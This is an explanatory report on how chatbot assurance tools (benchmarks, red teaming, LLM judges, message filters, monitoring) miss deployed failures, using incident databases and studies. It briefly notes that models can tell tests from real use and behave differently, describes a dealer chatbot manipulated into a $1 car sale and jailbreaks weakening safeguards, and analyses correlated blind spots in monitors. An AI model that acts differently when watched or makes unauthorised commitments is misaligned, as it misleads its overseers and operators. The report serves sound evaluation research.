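# Assurance tools for chatbots and the deployed failures they miss

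## How chatbot assurance works and what counts as detecting a failure

A chatbot is a program that converses with users in ordinary language. Older chatbots matched each question to a prewritten answer. Most new ones use a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. These chatbots compose a new reply each time, which lets them handle questions their makers didn't anticipate but makes them hard to check, because nobody can read the replies before users do.

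Companies gather evidence that a chatbot behaves acceptably by putting sets of questions to it before release, asking people to provoke it into misbehaving, screening messages while it runs, and reading complaints afterwards. An assurance tool is any method for gathering such evidence, before or after release. A deployed failure is a harmful or unintended outcome involving a chatbot in real use, rather than one that testers produced. The practical question is which deployed failures these tools would catch.

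### The parts of a chatbot service

The language model is one component of a larger product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), for example, distinguishes OpenAI's GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

Suppose a customer types a question about a refund into the interface of an airline's chatbot, a web page or an app. A message filter, a classifier that checks user inputs or chatbot outputs while the service runs, may screen the question first. The service then assembles the text the model will receive. This text usually starts with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions about role, tone and forbidden topics. The service may add material from memory, such as notes on the customer's earlier conversations. Often it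 also searches a database of documents and adds the best matches, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The model writes a reply, a second filter may check it, and the interface displays it with any links or disclaimers. The serving infrastructure consists of the machines and software that route requests, apply settings such as the degree of randomness, and determine which version of the model answers.

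A failure can start in any of these parts. If the search returns last year's refund policy, even a flawless model will repeat the wrong rule. *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots* (Stanley and Lettie, 2024), a report from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, points out that as the document database grows, the search is less likely to find all the most relevant documents, and the model may then mischaracterise its sources or make something up.

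Many tests examine only the model, without the rest of the chatbot application. Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *Measuring What Matters*, writing from Singapore's Government Technology Agency, which tests chatbots before they go public. One of the safety tests they reviewed poses multiple-choice questions, which is unlike how people talk to chatbots, and another runs models without any surrounding components. Those components can make a model less safe. They cite experiments in which adding document retrieval did so, and others in which small changes to the system prompt did. They test the whole application as a black box, sending it inputs and judging the outputs.

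Two audits found that chatbots behave differently in their public interfaces than through the API, the connection other software uses to query a model directly. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the API difference between two successive models, GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. Changing the system prompt, randomness and reasoning settings did not reliably close it. Safety behaviour can differ much more. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to users over many turns, ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times more often in the chat interface than through the API. With ChatGPT-5, the differences were much smaller and the overall direction reversed, with more negative behaviour in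 the chat interface. A tester who has only API results therefore cannot apply a standard correction to them.

### The tools, in the order a product meets them

Developers test a model early on with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts with a scoring rule. In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to provoke failures, and unlike a benchmark, red teaming can adapt to the system under test. Both can produce more answers than people can read, so developers often use automated graders, which are models or programs that mark each answer as a pass or a fail. A grader that is a language model is called an LLM judge.

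Whole-service tests use the finished application as a customer would, with the operator's prompts, documents and filters in place. Release tests run again whenever the model, its settings or its servers change, to find regressions, which are losses of quality or safety caused by the change. After launch, message filters check messages between the user and the chatbot, and production monitoring measures the live service using logs, sampled conversations, user feedback and incident reports.

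A clean result from an assurance tool is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find problems does not show that the risk is low, because red teams often miss bugs, especially when they have limited access or resources.

### Three conditions for detection

For a tool to detect a failure in time, it has to meet the situation in which the failure arises (sampled), it has to label the outcome a failure (recognised), and somebody, or some automatic control, has to respond (acted on). As a formula:

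P(detected) = P(sampled) × P(recognised given sampled) × P(acted on given recognised)

In an invented example, half of the failures of some kind arise in situations that a company's tests include. The grader flags 60% of those, and the team fixes half of the flagged failures before customers run into them. The company therefore catches and fixes only 15% of the failures in time (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5), and the other 85% get through, even though each stage handles at least half of what reaches it. A perfect grader would raise the share fixed in time only to 25%.

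This report introduces the formula to compare different kinds of tools. It is not an industry metric. Multiplying the factors does not assume that the stages are independent, because each factor is conditional on the one before. The formula works best for one kind of failure at a time, because an average of 0.15 could mean 0.3 for half of all failures and zero for the rest.

Each condition can fail while the others hold. Sampling failed in a study described by Bengio and colleagues, in which researchers fine-tuned models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. The benchmarks did not cover the situations in which warmth caused harm. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use and can behave differently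 in the two, so even realistic test prompts may not show how a model behaves after release.

Whether a tool detects a failure depends on what it counts as wrong. Goh and colleagues give the example of a refund chatbot whose operator wants it to decline all talk of self-harm for liability reasons. If the chatbot answers such a message safely and with empathy, a general safety classifier may pass the reply, even though the operator's policy required a refusal. This is a context mismatch, an answer that is acceptable in general but wrong for the particular user, place or service.

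New York City's business chatbot stayed up after people recognised it was giving answers that conflicted with the city's own policies. According to Stanley and Lettie, the city responded by adding a disclaimer to the website and redescribing the launch as a period of testing.

False alarms link the last two conditions. A grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable conversations it does not flag. In 100,000 conversations with 100 failures, a grader with 60% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 60 failures and 999 acceptable conversations, or about 17 false alarms for each real failure. With that many false alarms to review, a team may well act on fewer of the flags.

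### LILAC's method for finding the gaps

Stanley and Lettie described much of this problem in September 2024. Their report presents LILAC (List of Interventions for LLM-Assisted Chatbots), a catalogue that links problems with public chatbots to measures against them. They offered it to developers as a checklist and to researchers as a way to find weaknesses in existing assurance tools and decide what to study next.

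The research method has three steps. The researcher first picks one mitigation (the report's example is guardrails, or message filters), then surveys the products advertised as providing it and notes which risks each is claimed to cover. Any risk that no product is claimed to cover is a gap and a priority for research. For the remaining risks, the researcher measures how well each tool performs, since a product advertised as stopping toxic content might catch discriminatory language far better than harassment.

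Stanley and Lettie of MITRE derived ten categories of risk from 52 incidents. They also collected 30 mitigation strategies from papers, products and interviews, in a survey they admit was not entirely systematic. They sorted most of the strategies by six phases of a chatbot exchange, from processing the input to presenting the answer. They then linked a strategy to a risk if they had evidence that somebody had used it against that risk, or if they could "explain between ourselves" how it might help. The resulting map shows which strategies could plausibly work against each risk, but it doesn't measure how well they work. They proposed that other researchers survey guardrail products and make those measurements.

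Even by that generous standard, coverage is uneven. The map links 22 of the 30 strategies to false information but only eight to emotional bonds between user and chatbot, and none of those eight comes from the group for testing and configuring the model, which includes red teaming. Guardrails are the only strategy linked to all ten risks, but Stanley and Lettie caution that detection works better for some risks than for others. Until somebody carries out the third step, the number of links is little evidence of protection.

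MITRE has since turned LILAC into software. Its 2025 toolkit contains 23 descriptions of problematic content, written as instructions for an LLM judge, and a demonstration chatbot that can insert a chosen problem into a reply, detect it and try to repair it. MITRE now calls the software the LILAC Test Harness, puts the number of content types at 24, and includes a battery of tests to run before buying or deploying a chatbot. These tools are new detectors, and MITRE describes no comparison of rival products against the list of risks. MITRE's *Jeff Stanley* page lists two later publications, a risk discovery protocol and an overview of AI assurance, both from spring 2025, but no second version of the 2024 report.

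### Layered defences and shared blind spots

Every tool misses something, so companies use several. Stanley and Lettie drew their mitigations as slices of Swiss cheese, a metaphor the safety researcher James Reason introduced to explain accidents in complex systems. Each barrier against a hazard has holes, and harm occurs when the holes in all the barriers line up. According to *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, the holes in the original metaphor open and close at random.

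Layering safeguards is appealing because, if the layers fail independently, the chance that an attack passes all of them is the product of their separate miss rates (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together one time in ten, so nine of the safeguards add nothing. Likewise, two tools that each detect 15% of failures would together detect about 28% if their misses were independent, but only 15% if they missed the same cases.

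Real defences fall somewhere between these extremes. *SAGE* (2026), a proposal for layered guardrails, puts a limit on what they can guarantee. Let γ be the probability of some condition that may defeat all the layers at once, and let ε₁, ε₂ and so on be the miss rates of the layers when that condition is absent. Then:

P(all layers miss) ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × ε₂ × … × εₙ

The layers' separate miss rates multiply only when the shared condition does not hold. For illustration, if γ were 2% and two layers each missed 10%, the bound would be about 3%. A third such layer would lower it to 2.1%, and no number of further layers could bring it below 2%. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider, notes that even a small common cause can dominate the combined risk of failure in protection systems. One remedy in such systems is to have the two channels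 measure different physical quantities. For chatbots, *SAGE* recommends layers from different vendors, with different training data and separate policy categories.

Using models from different vendors may reduce shared errors less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against a third by chance, and more accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families graded the same items. Given the average correlation between their errors, the panel provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected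 if their errors were independent. The items asked whether one sentence follows from another, so the 2.2 figure should not be applied to judgements of chatbot safety. Still, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between LLM judges and a different kind of automated judge, though it could not separate the possible causes.

A deeper objection to Reason's Swiss cheese model is that it assumes failure is random. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes the model as an older conception that safety science has moved beyond for this reason. The objection has force for chatbots, because many of the gaps in their checks are fixed. A benchmark of single questions, a grader that reads one answer at a time and a filter that checks each message can all miss cumulative harm, which builds up over many messages although no single message breaks a rule. A fourth check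 of the same design, from any vendor, would leave the same gap, while even a crude review of whole conversations might find it. The three tools' own results would look clean, so evidence of the gap has to come from elsewhere, such as records of what has gone wrong in use.

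## What goes wrong in deployed chatbots

Most of what outsiders know about chatbot failures comes from news stories. Three public databases collect these stories. Court files, companies' own accounts and user reports add more cases. Each source covers some kinds of failure more than others.

### Where the records come from

Contributors to the AI Incident Database (AIID) send in reports, mostly news articles, and editors accept or reject them under a growing set of rules. Those rules define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated, so an entry does not prove that the harm occurred or that AI caused it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents there. Of the 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, most of whom pass on articles they happen to read.

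The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a larger and mostly automated collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor takes its articles from a news service that processes over 150,000 a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor, but many are not separate events. The software processes news in four-day windows, so a follow-up article a week later can be counted as a second incident. The monitor also includes some articles about general trends.

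AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. It is now an open public-interest collection. Because it covers controversies as well as incidents, it leans towards cases that have already drawn public criticism. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,478 entries from AIAAIC and thousands more from the other two databases. They warn that the same event can appear in more than one database.

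All three databases depend on the press and miss what it misses. Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel in which somebody has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it, and then the people running the database have to find the report and judge it to be in scope. This process easily captures a shocking reply from an American chatbot that goes viral, but mostly misses slow, diffuse harm to people journalists seldom write about. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, finds that the databases also over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, searched AIID and AIAAIC for incidents involving children and found 90 relevant ones among about 250 hits. Most fell into categories already in expert guidelines, which Kong attributes to how extreme the reported cases are.

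Court cases can offer better evidence, since the parties may have to produce documents and a judge may test them, but a lawsuit's claims are only allegations until a court rules. Court cases also over-represent harms with an identifiable victim, a provable loss and somebody willing to sue, as in Air Canada's dispute with a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed. A thousand customers who each received a slightly misleading answer would probably never go to court.

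Companies can trace a failure to its technical cause, as OpenAI did after a faulty GPT-4o update and Anthropic did after a period of degraded Claude replies. They also decide which postmortems to publish, and their choices favour faults users have already noticed. Popchanovska and colleagues point out that engineering fixes, retraining and changes to monitoring mostly stay in internal documents, while anyone can see lawsuits, regulatory orders and public statements.

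### Why the counts are not failure rates

Aviation researchers calculate deaths per passenger mile. By that measure, flying has become 81 times less deadly since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database's criteria page. The public cannot calculate a similar rate for chatbot failures because companies do not publish full counts of conversations, overall or by type.

A raw count of incidents therefore mixes three things, as Mengesha and colleagues explain: how much people use the systems, how often a use does harm, and how readily people notice and report it. In simplified form:

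reported incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

If use triples and the reported share doubles, the count rises sixfold although the chatbots are no more dangerous per use.

As an example, Mengesha and colleagues asked how many conversations US users had about suicide or self-harm in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Matching AIID entries rose from two in 2024 to twelve in 2025, but only six of the twelve were individual cases. The rest were safety tests and articles about general patterns. Matches in the OECD monitor rose from eight to 77, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

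OpenAI had said that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published results on how often its models replied to such users as desired. Mengesha and colleagues then combined these with usage figures. They estimated that the models replied badly in 2.4 million of about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024, and in 4 million of about 12 million in 2025. On these estimates, the number of harmful conversations grew by two-thirds, while the share of relevant conversations that went wrong fell from 60% to about 33%.

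The absolute figures are uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues applied ChatGPT's numbers to all chatbots, including companion apps popular with teenagers. OpenAI also measured its models on conversations it described as challenging, so extending those results to every such conversation probably overstates the harm. The researchers' simulation gave only 59% weight to the conclusion that use rose while harm per conversation fell or held steady. But even if the estimate for 2025 were a hundred times too high, there would have been 40,000 harmful conversations that year, compared with a dozen AIID entries.

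OECD analysts have instead measured incidents as a share of news coverage. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), an OECD conference talk, found that reported incidents are increasing in number but stable as a share of all AI-related events in the news. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. Both measure press attention, so a chatbot's operator can't use them to work out how often conversations go wrong.

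Press attention also shifts over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says that growing public interest produces more reports, but individual incidents attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. It says underreporting probably dominates by a wide margin. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes correcting for such effects with search-trend data and a model of reporting delays, which run from days to months. For self-driving cars, it can use the mileage that California's vehicle authority records, but chatbots have no comparable public record. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, states that none of its counts estimates how common a failure is.

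Incident records can still show that a kind of failure happens, and often how. That is enough to find gaps in assurance tools, because a single well-documented case proves there is a gap in any tool that could not have caught it.

### LILAC's 52 incidents

Stanley and Lettie used AIID in this way to build LILAC, their catalogue of chatbot risks and mitigations. In mid-2024 they searched the database for "chatbot" or "LLM" and got 135 hits. They kept an incident if a user had conversed with the system and its output had led to a negative outcome, or could have led to one according to the reports. This excluded incidents that concerned only, for example, account breaches or how a company had obtained its training data, and left 52.

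The incidents are grouped by theme into ten categories, seven for inappropriate outputs and three for chatbots that present themselves as people or partners. The appendix lists 23 of the 52 incidents under false information and 12 under toxic and disrespectful content. Bad advice and emotional bonds have five each, and leakage has four. Two incidents involve a chatbot in an inappropriate role, such as an AI "priest" that claimed to be a real member of the clergy. Three categories have one incident each: unintended deals, information that enables malicious actions, and chatbots serving as objects of fantasy, violence or abuse. These counts add up to 54 because two incidents appear in two categories each. The tenth category, biased statements and recommendations, has no incidents from the database and is based on published research.

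These numbers partly reflect what is newsworthy. A journalist can check an invented court case in minutes and quote it. Biased advice may become visible only when someone compares the answers given to many similar people, so no single conversation makes the news. Stanley and Lettie also caution that for most incidents affecting users' wellbeing, the effect is presumed without firm evidence.

### Blaming the model or the deployment

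Incident records are weaker evidence of which part of a chatbot service usually fails. Two studies of this question reached nearly opposite conclusions.

*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study for the AI testing company Giskard, reviewed more than 700 incidents from AIID, social media and news sites. It kept 68 failures of text chatbots and similar systems for which all or much of the conversation was public. More than a third involved misinformation. The study traced 76% of the failures to flaws in the model, 15% to intentional abuse and 9% to technical flaws.

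Jiao, Chen and colleagues coded 1,331 reported incidents involving children for *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (October 2026). They attributed 779 (59%) to human, organisational and deployment failures, and only 196 (15%) to model behaviour or technical failure. They attributed the rest to misuse (297) and the handling of private data (59).

The incidents came from the same three databases: 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID. After a pilot round, two team members independently coded each incident for the harm to the child, the wider harm to society and one primary failure mode, meaning the mechanism closest to the harm. They compared their codes on a random sample of 150 incidents before settling disagreements. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failure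 modes. Researchers conventionally want at least 0.80 for firm conclusions, so Jiao and colleagues treat all their findings on failure modes as provisional, including the split between 779 and 196. Agreement was also only moderate on whether to flag a plausible worst case when the harm was unconfirmed (0.58 on Cohen's kappa, a similar measure).

The most common failure mode was violating contextual norms, with 398 incidents. Jiao and colleagues give the example of My AI, a chatbot in Snap's messaging app that discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Another 227 incidents involved breaches of regulations or governance duties, and 146 involved overreliance or misleadingly human-like design.

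The study covers all AI, however, including robotaxis, apps that pupils used to make nude images of classmates, and a school weapons detector that mistook a bag of crisps for a gun. Sexualisation and sexual exploitation make up 447 incidents, a third of the total. The split between deployment and model failures could be quite different for chatbots alone. Despite the paper's title, the dataset has no field for benchmark results, so it cannot establish that the systems involved had passed their benchmarks.

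Much of the disagreement between the two studies probably comes from how the researchers selected and coded their cases. Le Jeune and colleagues required a published conversation, which favours failures that are visible in the chatbot's words. Jiao and colleagues allowed only one cause per incident, so when an operator puts a general-purpose chatbot in front of children and it gives an unsuitable answer, coders can attribute the failure entirely to the deployment. Two careful coders could read the same My AI conversation and fault the model for its reply or Snap for its choice of audience. Faulting the model suggests testing its answers, while faulting Snap suggests testing the finished app from a 13-year-old's account.

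### Failures that users notice and transcripts hide

Both studies depend on somebody making a failure public. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, August 2026) asked users instead. The researchers built a browser extension that lets people submit a ChatGPT conversation with its purpose, a note on how it went and a satisfaction score from 1 to 5. In a two-week pilot, 26 college students submitted 206 reports, 194 of which had a usable transcript. The researchers counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's note or score indicated that it had not met its goal.

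By that standard, 45 conversations (23.1%) failed, although the average satisfaction score was 4.19. One student sent 16 follow-up messages, gave the conversation a 4 and called the answers helpful, but noted that about 10% of the content was inaccurate, including some citations. The transcript showed no sign of this failure. The most common type of failure, with 15 cases, was a misreading, where the reply looked plausible but answered a different question from the one the student had in mind. Another ten conversations became repetitive without making progress, and seven had factual errors. For 11 failures, the coders could not identify a mechanism even with the student's note.

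Students reported failure in 30% of conversations with follow-up messages and in 12% of those without. A company that measures engagement by conversation length may be counting people as engaged when they are struggling to get a usable answer.

The 23.1% is not ChatGPT's failure rate, because the students came from one university and chose which conversations to submit, and the researchers had asked for ones worth reflecting on. Students also could not report errors they had missed, so seven factual errors is a minimum. Most of these failures wasted time but did no serious harm, and they would be unlikely to make the news. But they show why the second condition for detection, recognising a failure, may not be met. A reviewer or automated grader with only the transcript may lack the one fact that makes the answer wrong.

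### Eight classes of failure

For comparing assurance tools, grouping failures by what a tester would have to examine to find them is more useful than LILAC's categories, which describe what a chatbot did. Eight such classes cover the cases in the record, and Stanley and Lettie's 52 incidents include an example of each.

Chatbots sometimes state false information that people then act on. In the US case Mata v. Avianca, a lawyer used ChatGPT for research and presented the court with cases that did not exist. The court penalised two lawyers and their firm.

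An unintended commitment or action is a promise, deal or other step that the operator did not authorise. In December 2023 a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a new car for $1 after a user manipulated it into agreeing with any statement.

Help with wrongdoing covers information or work that assists a crime or an attack. Within a month of ChatGPT's launch, criminals, some with little or no coding experience, were reportedly using it to develop malware.

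Leakage is the disclosure of personal or confidential information. In March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT reportedly exposed users' chat titles and payment information to other users, and OpenAI temporarily shut the service down.

Abusive or biased output attacks, demeans or disadvantages people. Luda, a chatbot from the South Korean company Scatter Lab, used derogatory language about lesbians, Black people and people with disabilities.

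Cumulative harm includes the death of a 14-year-old after months of conversation with a Character.AI persona. The example in Stanley and Lettie's data is Jaswant Singh Chail, who formed a bond with a Replika companion chatbot that affirmed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Chail climbed the walls of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021 and later received a nine-year sentence.

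Tessa, the US National Eating Disorders Association's chatbot, gave weight-loss advice to people seeking help for eating disorders, which was a context mismatch.

Regression hit the delivery company DPD in January 2024, when its customer-service chatbot swore and criticised the company after a system update.

The table below shows which LILAC categories contribute to each class and classifies the typical case on three dimensions. Each dimension corresponds to a way that testing can miss a failure. A tester who only plays the attacker may overlook failures that ordinary questions trigger, a check on a single message cannot find harm that develops over many messages, and a test of the model alone cannot find a fault elsewhere in the service.

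| Failure class | LILAC categories | Adversary | Messages | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False information relied on | False information; bad advice (factual errors) | None | One | Model or surrounding system |
| Unintended commitment or action | Performative utterances | Sometimes | One | Mostly surrounding system |
| Help with wrongdoing | Information enabling malicious actions | Yes | One or many | Model |
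| Leakage | Leakage | Sometimes | One | Model or surrounding system |
| Abusive or biased output | Toxic and disrespectful content; biased statements; object of fantasy, violence and abuse | Sometimes | One | Model |
| Cumulative harm | Forms emotional bonds | None | Many | Model and surrounding system |
| Context mismatch | Bad advice (unsuitable for the user); inappropriate role | None | Usually one | Mostly surrounding system |
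| Regression | No category | None | One or many | Model or surrounding system |

Some of these markings are judgement calls. An unintended commitment, for instance, starts with the model's words, but the operator decides what the chatbot may promise and which actions it can trigger. Biased output counts as a one-message failure because each answer contains the bias, even if a tester needs many answers to see it.

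This report adds context mismatch and regression because LILAC has no category for either. Cumulative harm is broader than LILAC's "emotional bonds" category, because a long conversation can also strengthen a false belief in a user who feels no attachment to the chatbot. One of the five incidents in that category concerns romantic chatbots that harvested users' personal data, which is closer to leakage than to cumulative harm.

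Stanley and Lettie's data already contained regressions, where a service that had worked one way began to work another, filed under other headings. Their disrespectful content category included the DPD chatbot's swearing, bad advice included a February 2024 bug that made ChatGPT produce nonsense, and emotional bonds included a sudden change in the behaviour of Replika companions, which distressed paying users. Comparing replies before and after each change might have caught all three, while a filter for toxic language might have caught only the swearing.

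An incident can belong to two classes, because regression describes how a failure arose while the other classes describe the failure itself. The DPD incident was both a regression and abusive output, and in principle either a release test or an output filter could have stopped it.

Helping with wrongdoing is the only one of these failures that normally requires an adversary. This fits Le Jeune and colleagues' finding that intentional abuse caused 15% of their incidents, though their sample is small and consists of failures that became public. Attacks still deserve attention even if they are rare. In the same data, incidents in which users deliberately disrupted a chatbot's operation had medium or high impact on the company more often than incidents in which the chatbot lost track of a conversation.

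## Fixed benchmarks and what a good score leaves out

To build a safety benchmark, designers choose a list of hazards, write prompts for each one, collect the chatbot's responses, grade them and combine the grades into a score. Each step narrows what a company can learn about its own service from a good score.

### From a hazard list to a grade

AILuminate is MLCommons' benchmark for general-purpose chatbots. MLCommons is a consortium whose working group on AI risk includes academics, civil society experts and engineers from companies such as Google and Microsoft. Its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists twelve hazards. Five are physical: violent crime, sex-related crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. Five more are non-physical: defamation, hate, intellectual property, non-violent crime and privacy. The last two, sexual content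 and specialised advice, depend on context.

MLCommons has written over 24,000 prompts for each language. Developers can practise on 12,000 of them, and the official test uses another 12,000 that stay private. The prompts imitate malicious or vulnerable users with little or moderate knowledge of the subject. The chatbot replies once to each prompt, and a group of evaluator models, which make errors, decides which replies violate a written standard.

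MLCommons grades a chatbot mostly by comparing it with a reference system, composed from the two best-performing open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Suppose the reference system gave violating replies to 1% of the 12,000 prompts, or 120. A chatbot with fewer than 60 violations would rate "Very Good", one with 60 to 180 "Good", one with up to 360 "Fair", and one with more "Poor". Two chatbots rated "Good" could therefore differ threefold in violations. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has an absolute threshold, which requires violating replies to under 0.1% of prompts, or fewer than 12 in 12,000.

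In the English results for version 1.0, four of the 15 systems rated "Very Good", eight "Good", two "Fair" and one "Poor". None reached "Excellent". All were 2024-generation models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the grades are weak evidence about current products. MLCommons has since added French and drafted a separate benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from the university's institute for human-centred AI, notes that several frontier models rated "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate in standard use, but jailbreak attempts lowered the safety of every model tested.

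MLCommons acknowledges that its prompts are artificial, that the test covers only the listed hazards, and that it includes no sustained conversations. Because the test uses single replies, MLCommons also left out bias, which it considers a hazard that needs longer context or repeated interactions.

Several of the deployed failures described earlier fall outside AILuminate's list of hazards. The benchmark could plausibly catch a chatbot that demeans minorities, as Luda did, but it has no hazard category for agreeing to sell a car for $1. Because it tests a general-purpose model, it also has no airline refund policy to check replies against. An invented court case seems to fit the category for specialised advice, but such advice counts as a violation mainly when it lacks a disclaimer, so an invented case with a disclaimer could pass.

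### A factual test that penalises guessing

Testing for false information requires questions with known answers. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe such a test they built at Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. A program drafts questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It rewrites or discards ambiguous questions and tries the rest on models from many developers to keep the set difficult. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place.

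The model under test gets no documents and no web search. Its instructions are to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model then sorts the answers into four groups. For the coal question, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty counts as not attempted. The hallucination rate is:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

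The denominator leaves out correct answers. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it failed to get right, not that half of all its answers were false.

The current version has 3,000 private questions, and each model goes through them once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The autumn 2026 results vary widely. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported hallucination rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, against 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy of any model.

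A model's guessing rate has to be read together with its accuracy. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% guessing rate applies to the remaining 42%, and about 4.6% of all its responses were wrong. Jackson and colleagues also calculate an overall index, the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. That formula reproduces the published scores of both Gemini models to within a point. Working backward from Claude Opus 5.5's score of 48 implies that it got about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong. If so, it answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but gave nearly four times as many false answers. A company answering questions about medicines might therefore prefer Gemini 4 Carbon.

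A model that declined every question would score zero on the index, which in 2025 would have placed it fourth out of 36.

The test measures only what a model can recall and whether it declines to answer when it can't, so its rates do not apply directly to a finished chatbot. Customers mostly ask easier questions, few of them tell the chatbot not to answer when unsure, and many chatbots can look facts up.

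### What 210 safety benchmarks measure

AILuminate's gaps are common. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks from conferences and preprints. They found that 170 test predefined risks with predetermined triggers, such as a stock of known jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new examples of risks that researchers already anticipate. Five cover problems that are well documented in other research but rarely appear in safety tests, such as how models handle data unlike their training data. The remaining two look for behaviour nobody had foreseen.

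For 79% of the benchmarks, the main or only result is a proportion of passes and fails, so an insult can count as much towards the score as encouragement to commit suicide. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. Single exchanges are used in 68% of the benchmarks, so these cannot detect harm that builds up over several exchanges. About a third (34%) state which risks they leave out.

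Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative trends. They stopped collecting once further benchmarks revealed no new patterns, so the 210 are not a random sample. The review also gives every benchmark equal weight, regardless of how many developers use it. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which only 12 had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. The review's percentages describe the benchmarks researchers publish more accurately than the tests companies run before a release.

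Better design can avoid some of these limits. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues) evaluates models in simulated conversations of several turns, using 809 measures of helpful or harmful behaviour. Ten models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the undesirable ones in only 53.1%. The rankings changed with the weights given to different measures, so which model looks safest depends partly on those weights.

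A good score on one benchmark also does not predict a good score on another. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, tested 12 models on four benchmarks for agents, systems that take actions as well as converse. Agreement between the four rankings was 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. Some disagreement is expected because the benchmarks covered three different kinds of risk, but the result is still a reason not to call a model safe based on only one of them.

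### Adjusting a score for what people ask

A benchmark's designers decide how many prompts each hazard gets, while users decide how often it comes up. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

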